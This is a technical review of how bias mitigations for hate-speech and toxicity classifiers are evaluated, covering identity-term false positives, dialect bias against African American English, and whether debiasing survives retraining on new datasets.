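| Hate speech, tweets | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Sexism, tweets | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
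| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |

F1 rose in all four rows, and FPR rose in three. An evaluator who ran the hate-speech model only on *HateCheck* would report that edits cut false positives by two thirds, while one who used only the tweets would report that they made the bias worse.

### Why the two test sets disagree

The hate-speech edits came from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Its annotators often flipped a label by replacing the target (for instance, "black people" with "the local council"), making the sentiment positive, negating the attack or quoting hate to comment on it. *HateCheck* has harmless test cases of all these kinds. Positive statements, negated hate, condemned hate and abuse of unprotected targets make up 828 of its 1,165 harmless cases, or 71%. Training on these edits therefore covered most of the kinds of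 sentence that *HateCheck* uses to measure false positives.

Vidgen and colleagues warn that the suite may not be "truly independent" of their data. They found 21 texts that appear in both, ignoring capitals and punctuation. So few copies could hardly explain such a large improvement, but the similar construction of the suite and the data could. Sen and colleagues found positive statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" among the cases that only the model trained on edits got right.

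The harmless tweets did not match the edits in this way. They came from HatEval, and Sen and colleagues selected them with a word list that included slurs. A model that has improved on one kind of harmless post will show little benefit where that kind is rare. The results don't prove that this happened, because the paper doesn't split the tweets by kind. The sexism results fit the explanation, though. Most of the sexism edits changed gender words instead of showing them in friendly sentences, and FPR rose on both test sets.

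For hate speech, the higher FPR of the model trained on edits seems to come from flagging more tweets overall, and the model may separate hateful from harmless tweets better than before. It caught 76% of the hateful tweets and flagged 43% of the harmless ones, while the unmitigated model caught 56% and flagged 36%. If a site ignored about a quarter of the edit-trained model's flags at random, the model would still catch 56% of hateful tweets but would flag only 32% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold would probably work better than ignoring flags at random.

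The same calculation is less favourable for sexism. Randomly removing flags from the model with edits until both models caught 36% of sexist tweets would leave it with an FPR of 20%, compared with 16% for the model without edits. Raising the threshold instead might close that gap, but the paper reports no results at other thresholds.

A check on the training corpus would have given some warning. On in-corpus texts with gender words, the sexism model's FPR rose from 0.21 to 0.41. The hate-speech model's FPR rose from 0.00 to 0.10, but that test had only 40 harmless texts, so the rise reflects about four false positives.

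### Mixing types of edit

Sen and colleagues also trained models on construct-driven edits alone, on construct-agnostic edits alone and on an equal mixture of the two. Edits made up 20% of the training data in these experiments because there were too few of some types to fill half. On *HateCheck*, BERT had its highest FPR with construct-driven edits, for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, the mixture lowered FPR without lowering F1. The ranking of the edit types was less clear on the tweets, although construct-driven edits again led to a high FPR for hate speech.

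Mixing edit types is a sensible precaution because the model sees the identity term with both labels if some pairs keep the term in both versions and change something else. But the best evidence for mixing comes from the test set that most resembles the edits.

Language models can write edits more cheaply than people can, but the edits may be mislabeled. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) checked samples of edits by ChatGPT and two other systems. ChatGPT's edits failed to flip the label in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech, and the other two systems did worse. One of them changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still sexist but would be labeled harmless in the training data. Human edits gave the best out-of-corpus F1 for hate speech. Sen and colleagues warn that edits can strengthen the association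 between identity words and hate, but they did not measure the false positive rate.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, use *HateCheck*'s 421 shared templates to separate the effect of an identity term from that of the sentence around it. Let e(t,g) be 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 if it gets it right. Then

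excess error(g) = average over t of [e(t,g) − average of e(t,h) over the other six groups h]

If a model misses a hateful template only in the version about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses the versions about three of the other six groups, the template adds 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If it misses all seven versions, the template adds 0, so a sentence that is hard whichever group it names cancels out. Wang and Song calculate the measure separately for hateful templates (excess FNR) and harmless ones (excess FPR).

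Four general-purpose language models tested in September 2026 (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) all had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full suite. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless cases.

GLM's apparent bias against black people came partly from the test content. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about them and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but 8 of the 13 false positives about black people were reclaimed slurs, which *HateCheck* includes only for some groups. On the shared templates, the excess FPR was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the other false-positive gaps also shrank towards zero. Flagging reclaimed slurs still silences the people who use them, but a mitigation aimed at neutral identity terms would not fix that problem.

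The excess false negative rate (FNR) for hate against women did not disappear in this way. It was 8.3 points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless but flagged the same sentence when it was about trans people.

Some of these swaps may change the meaning. "That woman" is an everyday way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person being trans, so a threat against the first may sound personal and a threat against the second hateful. This could explain part of the gap, but it can't explain Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", and *HateCheck*'s annotators had agreed on the labels for all the groups.

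Wang and Song then added *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. This is itself a mitigation, but it reduced the excess FNR for women only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither reduction was statistically significant. It also raised Hy4's excess FNR for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's output cited this omission as the reason for some of the new errors. Guard models, which developers train specifically for moderation, would need a separate test.

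### What to run after a bad result

Suppose a mitigated classifier has a much higher false positive rate for one group on an unseen corpus than on test data from its training corpus, or that mitigation helps much less on the unseen corpus. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort.

1. Score the unmitigated model on the same posts, and compare the two models at thresholds that give them equal FNRs. If the gain returns, the threshold was the problem.
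2. Take the group's harmless posts from the new corpus and swap the identity term for that of a group the model seldom gets wrong. Leave out posts whose meaning changes. Count how many posts each model flags before and after the swap.
3. Run both models on templates that are identical for all groups, and calculate excess FPR and excess FNR. Use templates that played no part in designing the mitigation.
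4. Sort the harmless posts into plain mentions, quoted hate, reclaimed slurs and whatever else the corpus contains, and compare the models within each kind.

The second step might produce these invented figures for 300 harmless posts about Muslims:

| Model | Flagged as written | Flagged after the swap | Effect of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 120 (40%) | 84 (28%) | 12 points |
| Mitigated | 90 (30%) | 84 (28%) | 2 points |

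The mitigation has removed five sixths of the identity term's effect, even though an FPR of 30% looks like a failed fix. The other 28 percentage points come from something else in the posts, possibly related words such as "mosque". The evaluator can test this by swapping those words too.

The results of the second and third steps can combine in four ways for the mitigated model:

| Term raises FPR in real posts? | Term raises FPR in templates? | Likely explanation | Next step |
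|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The fix has failed for this group | Check whether it covered the term, then refit it |
| Yes | No | The fix works in simple sentences but not in this platform's posts | Add harmless training posts from the platform |
| No | Yes | The model still reacts to the term, but other content decides the result in these posts | Test again before using the model elsewhere |
| No | No | The posts are harder, or related words or the labels are at fault | Compare kinds of post and reread the labels |

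A "no" is evidence that the mitigation worked only if the sample was large enough and the term did raise the unmitigated model's FPR.

The evaluator should repeat the swaps on hateful posts, since a fix that stops the model reacting to "Muslim" may also make it miss attacks on Muslims.

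## Checking dialect bias when the labels are themselves biased

A false positive rate compares a classifier's decisions with human labels. Those labels are mostly usable for identity terms, because few annotators would call "I am a gay man" abusive. They are less reliable for African American English (AAE), because annotators often label ordinary AAE posts as abusive, so the test set contains the bias it is supposed to measure.

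Suppose a test set has 1,000 AAE tweets, of which 100 are abusive and 900 harmless. The annotators label the abusive ones correctly but also label 300 harmless tweets as abusive. Before mitigation, the classifier flags 90 of the abusive tweets, 270 of the mislabelled ones and 90 of the 600 correctly labelled harmless ones. After mitigation, it flags only 120 of the mislabelled tweets, and the other two counts stay the same.

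| Judged by | FPR before | FPR after | FNR before | FNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 90/600 = 15% | 90/600 = 15% | 40/400 = 10% | 190/400 = 48% |
| Correct labels | 360/900 = 40% | 210/900 = 23% | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |

The mitigation stopped the classifier from flagging 150 harmless tweets as abusive, and the classifier missed no more abuse than before. When scored against the annotators' labels, however, the mitigation appeared to have no benefit and to make the classifier miss almost half the abuse.

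### How annotators and classifiers treat AAE

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone. For AAE tweets shown alone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when workers saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. These lower figures aren't necessarily correct either, since some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. But labels that change this easily with what workers are told are a poor standard for judging a classifier.

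Sap and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta corpora and ran them on two unseen collections of tweets. One has dialect labels from a model, and the other contains tweets by survey participants who reported their own race. The in-corpus columns below give false positive rates for the "offensive" class (Davidson) or the "abusive" class (Founta). The other columns give the average probability the classifier assigned to that class.

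| Trained on | In-corpus: AAE / white-aligned | Unseen, by dialect: AAE / white-aligned | Unseen, by author: African American / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 46.3% / 9.0% | 38.7% / 18.5% | 20.0% / 13.5% |
| Founta | 26.0% / 4.5% | 24.6% / 11.4% | 10.8% / 7.4% |

"White-aligned" English is the language typical of mostly white neighbourhoods. The bias carries over to unseen tweets. The gap between author groups is smaller than the gap between dialects, probably in part because African American authors don't write every tweet in African American English.

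Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter corpora and compared how often each one flagged tweets by users who mostly write in AAE and by users who mostly write in white-aligned English. All five flagged AAE tweets more often. The Founta classifier labeled 17.8% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 8.0% of white-aligned tweets, and the Davidson classifier labeled 17.3% of AAE tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one of the corpora, but its classifier still labeled AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often. Racism in the Waseem corpus was the only class predicted less often for AAE tweets, and the classifier hardly ever predicted it for either group.

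The difference could simply reflect swearing. To check, they compared only tweets containing "bitch" or the n-word spelled with a final "a". The Founta and Davidson classifiers put nearly all of these tweets in an abusive class regardless of dialect, so the gap in flagging almost disappeared. However, the two words are too rare to explain the original gap. They appear in at most 4% of the AAE tweets and 0.7% of the others, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 15 percentage points between the two groups in the Founta classifier's combined flag rate for hate and abuse.

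### How a model guesses the dialect

Almost all these tests rely on one dialect model, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built as follows:

1. They took 59.2 million tweets with a recorded location, looked up the racial make-up of the small census area each came from, and averaged it over each author's tweets.
2. They trained a topic model with four topics, one each for the African American, white, Hispanic and Asian shares of the population. The model assumes that an author's language tends to match the neighbourhood, but it lets each tweet have its own mix.
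3. For a new tweet, the model estimates how much of the wording belongs to each topic. Researchers often call a tweet AAE if the African American share is at least 80%.

The model picked up real features of the dialect. Of 31 spellings that linguists associate with AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were more typical of the African American topic. Grammatical constructions such as "I be tripping" were about 9 to 14 times as common in tweets by users whom the model linked to AAE. Blodgett and colleagues still describe the census figures as a rough proxy, because not all African Americans speak AAE and some people who speak it aren't African American. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the model's AAE score and authors' self-reported race.

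Random errors in the dialect labels make a bias look smaller. If a fifth of the tweets labeled AAE are actually in white-aligned English, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8. Systematic errors can make the bias look larger. If the dialect model treats swearing as a sign of AAE, the "AAE" group will contain more swearing, and any classifier that tends to flag swearwords will appear biased against the dialect. Comparing a mitigated and an unmitigated model on the same tweets removes some of this problem, because the labeling errors are the same for both.

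### How few harmless AAE tweets the corpora contain

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) reports that annotators labelled 98% of the African American English (AAE) tweets in the Davidson dataset as toxic, compared with 80% of the other tweets. In the Founta dataset, the shares were 84% and 26%. The test sets therefore had only about 13 AAE tweets labelled non-toxic from Davidson and 17 from Founta, so if a classifier changes its decision on one of them, the false positive rate for AAE tweets moves by 6 to 8 percentage points.

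Their own mitigation passes any flagged AAE tweet to a second classifier trained on AAE. On Founta, it lowered the AAE false positive rate from 22.9% to 18.3%, a reduction of less than one tweet on average. They read all 17 AAE tweets the system got wrong in one run and judged that the annotators had mislabelled at least six. In another three, the dialect model had misclassified other English as AAE.

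Halevy and colleagues therefore also report the ratio of flag rates, which needs no labels for abuse:

flag ratio = P(flagged | AAE) / P(flagged | other English)

On Founta the ratio remained above 3 even with their mitigation. They tested it only on held-out tweets from the training corpora.

### Learned-Mixin and AFLite

Zhou, Sap and colleagues ran the most informative comparison in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). They trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset with several bias mitigations, then tested the resulting classifiers both within that dataset and on tweets by users of known race.

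Learned-Mixin trains the main classifier alongside a deliberately crude one. The crude "bias-only" model sees nothing but the tweet's four dialect probabilities and predicts from them whether annotators called it toxic. During training, the two predictions are combined:

combined prediction = softmax[log p + g(x) × log b]

Here p is the main model's probabilities for "toxic" and "harmless", b is the bias-only model's probabilities, and g(x) is the learned weight given to the bias-only model on tweet x. Softmax rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. An extra penalty discourages the system from ignoring the bias-only model by setting g(x) to zero.

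Suppose the bias-only model gives an AAE tweet a 90% chance of being toxic, while the main model gives it 50%. With g(x) = 1, the combined prediction is 90% toxic. If the annotators labelled the tweet "toxic", the loss is already small, so training does little to make the main model associate AAE with toxicity. If they labelled it "harmless", the loss is large, and training pushes the main model to use evidence in the words. The bias-only model is discarded after training.

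AFLite needs no description of the bias. It trains many simple linear classifiers on different parts of the data, has each predict the labels of the tweets it wasn't trained on, and discards the tweets whose labels are usually predicted correctly. It repeats this until the dataset shrinks to a chosen size. Like dataset cartography, the sorting method that Ramponi and Tonelli tested, it aims to drop tweets that a model can classify with a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues tried both filters, keeping a third of the tweets each time, and used a random third as a control.

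All these methods are limited because they learn from the annotators' labels. Learned-Mixin discourages the classifier from using dialect as a shortcut, but a harmless AAE tweet labelled "toxic" is still a training example of toxicity.

### The best in-corpus result didn't transfer

The unseen test used 12,000 tweets from the same survey participants as Sap and colleagues' study. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so Zhou and colleagues compared flag rates. The last row shows a relabelling experiment described below.

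| Training | AAE FPR, in-corpus | White authors flagged | African American authors flagged | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% | 5.37 | 1.74 |
| Learned-Mixin, dialect | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% | 5.06 | 1.67 |
| Random third | 16.67% | 8.28% | 13.24% | 4.96 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.84% | 7.32% | 11.64% | 4.33 | 1.59 |
| Most ambiguous third | 15.99% | 6.75% | 12.17% | 5.42 | 1.80 |
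| Hardest third | 13.71% | 6.36% | 11.67% | 5.31 | 1.84 |
| Easiest third | 19.46% | 8.46% | 16.30% | 7.83 | 1.94 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% | 3.67 | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest third, the tweets whose labels the model was least confident about, gave the best in-corpus result of any filter. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 394 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement from 16.84% to 13.71% amounts to about 12 tweets. On the unseen tweets, the gap between the flagging rates for African American and white authors barely moved, and the ratio rose from 1.74 to 1.84. The model flagged African American authors slightly less often, but its rate for white authors fell by almost as many percentage points. Training on a random third of the data left a smaller gap than training on the hardest third.

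AFLite showed the opposite pattern. Its in-corpus FPR exactly matched the unmitigated model's, but AFLite reduced the author gap by about a point. Anyone choosing a filter by the in-corpus figures would have rejected AFLite and picked the hardest third.

The two tests measure slightly different things, which may explain part of their disagreement. In-corpus FPR covers harmless tweets in AAE, while the author gap covers everything the participants wrote, much of it not in AAE. A fix that helps only with AAE will therefore have a smaller effect on the author gap. If the 374 African American participants, out of 4,132, wrote a proportionate share of the 12,000 tweets, they wrote about 1,090, and sampling error makes each gap uncertain by about 2 points either way. Comparisons between models on these same tweets are more precise, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

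The methods had more effect on bias tied to particular words than on dialect bias. A Learned-Mixin model aimed at identity terms, slurs and swearwords cut the FPR on harmless tweets with swearwords from 64.7% to 44.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. A version aimed only at swearwords had a higher FPR on tweets with identity terms than the unmitigated model (14.0% vs. 10.2%). Zhou and colleagues report only F1 for their out-of-corpus test of word bias, which used 3,000 hand-written sentences.

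### Correcting the labels by machine

Zhou and colleagues then tried changing the labels. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four example translations from AAE into white-aligned English and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training set. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. This relabelled 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, including one that asked for retweets and used "fuck with" to mean "like". Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and, on average, agreed with 84% of them.

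The retrained model had the lowest AAE FPR (12.69%) and the smallest author gap (3.67 points). Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on bad ones. Their results support this, but the margin is small. The retrained model flagged African American authors about one point less often than AFLite did, or roughly 11 tweets if the estimate of 1,090 tweets is right. The relabelling also changed labels in only one direction and only for AAE. A model could therefore score well by flagging fewer AAE tweets, whether or not they were abusive, and nobody measured how much abuse the retrained model missed in them.

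They strongly caution against using the method in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training, and models like it sometimes produce toxic text themselves. A translation can also tone a tweet down. In one relabelled example, GPT-3 replaced the n-word with "guy". That may be right for this tweet, but the same substitution would hide the word when it is used as a slur.

### If one group really writes more abuse

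Comparing flag rates between African American and white authors tests for bias only if both groups write abusive tweets equally often. Sap and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues state this assumption but don't test it. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the category, which allows a rough check. In the most extreme case, 3% of African American authors' tweets and 0.1% of white authors' tweets would be abusive, and the classifier would flag all of them. Abusive tweets would then account for 2.9 points of the unmitigated model's 5.37-point gap, so at least 2.47 points would come from false positives.

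The check is weaker for the relabelled model, where the same extreme case would leave less than a point. It also depends on how abuse is defined. If all profanity counts, more than 3% of tweets may be abusive, and the groups may differ by more. For racist abuse, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber expect the opposite difference between the groups, since African Americans are often its targets.

The change in the gap is easier to interpret than the gap itself. Both models score the same tweets, so the fall from 5.37 to 3.67 can't come from a difference in how abusive the groups are. It could come from the model with the smaller gap missing more real abuse by African American authors, which a test without labels can't detect.

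Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if a second model can guess the dialect from its internal representation. They made a stronger assumption, treating all 20,000 tweets in an unseen AAE collection as harmless. This is reasonable for a rough estimate, because only about 2% of the tweets contained a term from a short list of hate words, compared with about 20% in the hate-speech corpora. With adversarial training, the share wrongly called abusive fell from 16.44% to 14.29% for the model trained on Founta, but the share called offensive rose from 23.68% to 24.34% for the one trained on Davidson.

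### Later attempts

Most later work has gone back to testing on one corpus. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, trained three models together. A generator selects some of a tweet's words. One predictor estimates toxicity from those words alone, and another uses the same words plus the tweet's dialect. Training penalises the generator if the second predictor does better, which should push it towards words that mean the same thing in every dialect.

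This lowered the FPR on AAE tweets from 16.9% to 14.0%. When Chuang and colleagues used categories of offensive words and identity terms instead of dialects, the FPR rose to 19.6%, so reducing bias tied to those words increased dialect bias. Biased labels also undermine the method. If annotators penalise AAE itself, knowing the dialect helps to predict their labels, and the generator could meet its training objective by selecting words that reveal the dialect. Chuang and colleagues tested only on Founta.

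Lu and colleagues proposed counterfactual causal debiasing, which separates what a listed word contributes alone from what it contributes in context. One part of their model sees the whole tweet, another only the listed identity terms, slurs and swearwords, and a third a combination of the two. At test time, they subtract the prediction based on the listed words alone:

debiased score = score from all three parts − score from the listed words alone

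On Founta, this cut the false positive rate on tweets with identity terms from 8.4% to 2.9%. Their out-of-corpus test did not measure bias. They did not study dialect bias, although their list includes words common in African American English. In a sample of Founta tweets, 558 contained the n-word with a final "a", and annotators had labelled 541 of those as toxic. If many of those labels are wrong, a model that learns to use the word's context will have correct predictions counted as errors.

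Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tried two forms of adversarial training on Founta in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, a student-style report that appeared online only in 2025. They built two training sets, each with equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets. In the first, each dialect kept its original mix of labels, so AAE had a larger share of abusive tweets, and the mitigations had almost no effect. In the second, both dialects had the same mix of labels, and the gap between dialects in how often the model recognised normal tweets shrank from 19.9 points to 13.5 or 15.0.

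Part of that gain came from treating white-aligned tweets worse. Under one method, the FPR for the "hateful" class rose from 2.3% to 5.8% on white-aligned tweets and from 1.5% to 4.4% on AAE tweets. The gap in how often the model predicted "abusive" widened, and the benefit disappeared when Iftimie and Zinn merged the classes into abusive and not abusive. They ran no test outside Founta. Their result still suggests that a mitigation that works on a balanced training set may do nothing for a team that trains on an ordinary one.

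### Tests that don't depend on the original labels

Three kinds of test set avoid relying on the original annotators, and each has a different weakness.

Tweets from users whose race is known come closest to what users experience. The evaluator reports both groups' flag rates for the mitigated and unmitigated models, along with the gap and the ratio between the groups, because the model Zhou and colleagues trained on the hardest third of their data improved one and worsened the other. The main weakness of this test is that it assumes both groups post abuse at the same rate. This is less of a problem with material that is unlikely to contain abuse, such as the two collections of spoken interviews that *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) includes alongside posts from YouTube and Twitter.

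**Paired texts** express the same meaning in AAE and in another variety of English, so neither side can be more abusive if the translation is good. Sap and colleagues give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which Perspective scored at 95% toxic, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. With s for the classifier's score,

dialect penalty = average over pairs of [s(AAE version) − s(other version)]

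and the mitigation gain is the fall in this penalty. The evaluator should also count pairs in which the model flags only the AAE version, because a change in score may not alter any decision.

The quality of the translations is the weak point. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used both machine-translated and human-written pairs to test reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots. Using both is sensible because a result that appears in each is unlikely to be an artefact of machine translation. Some pairs should be harmful in both versions, to check whether classifiers miss harmful text written in AAE. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one safety filter for image generators over-flagged harmless AAE requests, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful ones.

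Of the three, only **tweets relabelled by AAE speakers** can give both an FPR and an FNR on real posts. Recruiting annotators by race alone isn't enough. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' race did not affect how they rated AAE posts, but those with more racist beliefs rated them as more toxic. The evaluator should choose people who know the dialect, have several of them read each tweet, and include tweets that the original annotators called abusive.

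Relabelling a whole corpus is expensive, so AAE speakers can first relabel the tweets that only one of the two models flags, then a random sample of the rest to estimate the total numbers of harmless and abusive tweets. If the budget covers only one test, paired texts are the best way to find out whether a classifier still reacts to the dialect, but they can't show how often it wrongly flags tweets by people who speak it.

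## When the classifier is retrained on the new dataset

Organisations that download a classifier often train it further on their own labelled posts, which changes the weights that a mitigation adjusted. If they do not repeat the mitigation, they depend on its effect lasting through the further training. A small forum is likely to be in this position because it can label some posts as abusive or harmless but has no list of identity terms, no dialect labels and nobody to tune a fairness method. A larger platform can repeat the mitigation on its own posts, so it needs to know whether a method that worked on one dataset tends to work on others.

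### Two methods that act during training

Explanation regularisation penalises a classifier for relying on listed words. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), by Brendan Kennedy and colleagues, introduced it for hate speech. In its simplest form, training minimises

loss = classification loss + α × Σ over listed words w in x of φ(w,x)²

Here φ(w,x) is the change in the model's prediction when word w is removed from text x, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If "Muslims are welcome here" scores 0.7 and "are welcome here" scores 0.2, φ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25α. The penalty also applies to hateful posts, so the model has to rely on the other words to detect hate.

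Kennedy and colleagues tested their model by direct transfer on news articles that mention the listed groups. False positives fell sharply, and in-corpus detection was as good as before or better. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared many versions of the method and found little effect on in-corpus performance but sometimes large gains on unseen data, so an in-corpus test can understate the method's benefit.

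Adversarial training works on the encoder, the part of the network that turns a text into numbers before the output layer turns those numbers into a score. A second model, the adversary, tries to predict a protected attribute, such as dialect, from the encoder's numbers. The two sides have opposing aims:

adversary: minimise L(attribute)

encoder and output layer: minimise L(abuse) − λ × L(attribute)

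L(attribute) is the adversary's loss, L(abuse) is the classification loss and λ sets the balance between them. If the adversary does no better than chance, the encoder's output no longer contains the attribute in a form the adversary can use. The trainer can update the adversary and the rest of the model in turn, or reverse the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Iftimie and Zinn tried both. Adversarial training needs an attribute label for every training text, while explanation regularisation needs only a word list.

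### Debiasing on one corpus, then training on another

Jin and colleagues ran the main test of whether bias mitigation carries over to a new dataset. They trained RoBERTa on one corpus with mitigation, replaced the output layer, and then trained the whole network on a second corpus without mitigation. They trained the control the same way, but without mitigation in either round.

For identity terms, they used explanation regularisation with 25 listed words. The table shows the summed FPR gap on template sentences, the FPR on *New York Times* sentences that mention one of the 25 terms, and F1 for hate on the second corpus. The figures are averages over six runs, with standard deviations for the two bias measures.

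| Training | Template gap | FPR on news | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab only | 20.01 ± 5.7 | 27.9% ± 7.3 | 49.6 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 14.00 ± 0.8 | 33.3% ± 10.6 | 47.8 |
| Stormfront with mitigation, then Gab | 12.23 ± 3.3 | 24.7% ± 4.8 | 49.9 |
| Gab with mitigation | 4.20 ± 1.6 | 18.8% ± 11 | 43.4 |
| Stormfront only | 11.51 ± 5.1 | 26.9% ± 10 | 53.7 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 8.26 ± 2.5 | 23.0% ± 1.1 | 55.8 |
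| Gab with mitigation, then Stormfront | 6.86 ± 1.1 | 18.8% ± 1.1 | 56.4 |
| Stormfront with mitigation | 3.80 ± 0.4 | 16.3% ± 8.0 | 51.5 |

Training on two corpora, which explained most of the improvement on the templates from Stormfront to Gab, did so in the other direction too, where it accounts for 3.25 of the 4.65 points. To judge whether the rest could be chance, an evaluator can compare it with the standard error of the difference between two averages of six runs:

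standard error = √[(s₁² + s₂²) / 6]

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The remaining gains are 1.77 points with a standard error of 1.4 and 1.40 points with a standard error of 1.1, so neither is distinguishable from chance.

The news sentences provide better evidence that mitigation carries over. When the second corpus was Stormfront, mitigation lowered the FPR by 4.2 points, from 23.0% to 18.8%, with a standard error of 0.6. When it was Gab, the FPR fell by 8.6 points, but the runs varied so much that the standard error was 4.8. Jin and colleagues also measured the gap on the second corpus's own test posts, where it shrank on Gab (47.5 to 42.7) but not on Stormfront (17.8 to 18.0). They consider these figures less reliable because the test sets are small.

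Some of the mitigation probably survived retraining, though much less than refitting would have achieved. Carrying the mitigation over had the advantage of not reducing F1, whereas refitting on Gab lowered it by about 6 points.

Mitigation kept more of its effect when retraining used similar posts. Jin and colleagues split the Gab corpus in half, mitigated bias on one half and retrained on the other. The template gap was 10.02, against 17.67 for the control, a reduction more than four times as large as after the move from Stormfront to Gab. A forum should therefore expect more from a classifier debiased on posts similar to its own, though the same experiment with dialect bias on the Founta tweets brought no clear benefit.

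### Dialect bias and several biases at once

For dialect, the first corpus was Founta and the second was Davidson. The test followed Xia and colleagues in counting 20,000 AAE tweets as harmless. In a manual check of a sample, Jin and colleagues found 93% clearly non-toxic. The models flagged these shares of the tweets:

| Mitigation | Davidson only | Founta, then Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 21.0% |
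| Explanation regularisation | 23.4% | 19.7% |
| Adversarial training | 22.5% | 18.8% |

The models in the right-hand column received the mitigation only while training on Founta. Training on Founta first, without the mitigation, made almost no difference, so the fall from 21.0% to 18.8% came from the mitigation. That fall is about twice the spread across the control's three runs.

Retraining the classifier on the new dataset made the bias worse, and carrying over the already trained classifier worked better. One possible reason is that the Davidson corpus has too few African American English (AAE) tweets labelled harmless for a mitigation method to learn much from. Nobody measured how much abuse in AAE the carried-over classifier missed.

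Jin and colleagues then trained a single model to reduce identity-term and dialect bias together, using one corpus for each, and retrained it on a third. When the model was trained on Gab and Founta and retrained on Stormfront, the template gap was between 8.40 and 8.90, compared with 11.04 in the control. When it was trained on Stormfront and Founta and retrained on Gab, one combination of methods left the gap almost unchanged (12.29 against 12.43) and another raised it to 21.25.

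The Gab and Founta model flagged fewer AAE tweets than a model trained only on Davidson, and the paper therefore describes it as successful against both biases. However, the unmitigated control flagged 19.0% of these tweets and the mitigated versions flagged 18.6% and 18.9%, so nearly all the dialect improvement came from the additional training data. Adding a third task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies, made training unstable. One version produced a usable model in only one of six runs when retrained to work out what pronouns refer to.

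### Why retraining doesn't erase everything

Some of the effect survives even though nothing in the second round of training stops the model from relearning the old association. To look for a reason, Jin and colleagues tracked φ, the influence of the identity terms on the prediction, during that round. They also tracked its gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in the model's weights would affect φ.

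In the mitigated model, both started low and stayed low. A small gradient means that the first updates, which only optimize classification, hardly change how much the identity terms matter. Jin and colleagues suggest that carry-over works when the first round ends at a point where the model classifies well while relying little on identity terms. If the penalty were only suppressing a strong tendency to rely on those terms, the model would presumably return to them once the penalty was removed. The measurements fit this account, but no experiment tested whether changing the gradients changes carry-over.

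Freezing the encoder and training only the new output layer, to preserve the mitigation, had mixed results. From Stormfront to Gab, it cut the template gap from 12.23 to 7.82 but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. From Gab to Stormfront, it raised the FPR on news from 18.8% to 35.4%, and in the dialect test it raised the share of flagged AAE tweets from 18.8% to 35.2%. Jin and colleagues think a frozen encoder leaves the output layer so limited that it relies on simple, misleading cues. Penalising changes to the weights instead of preventing them didn't help overall.

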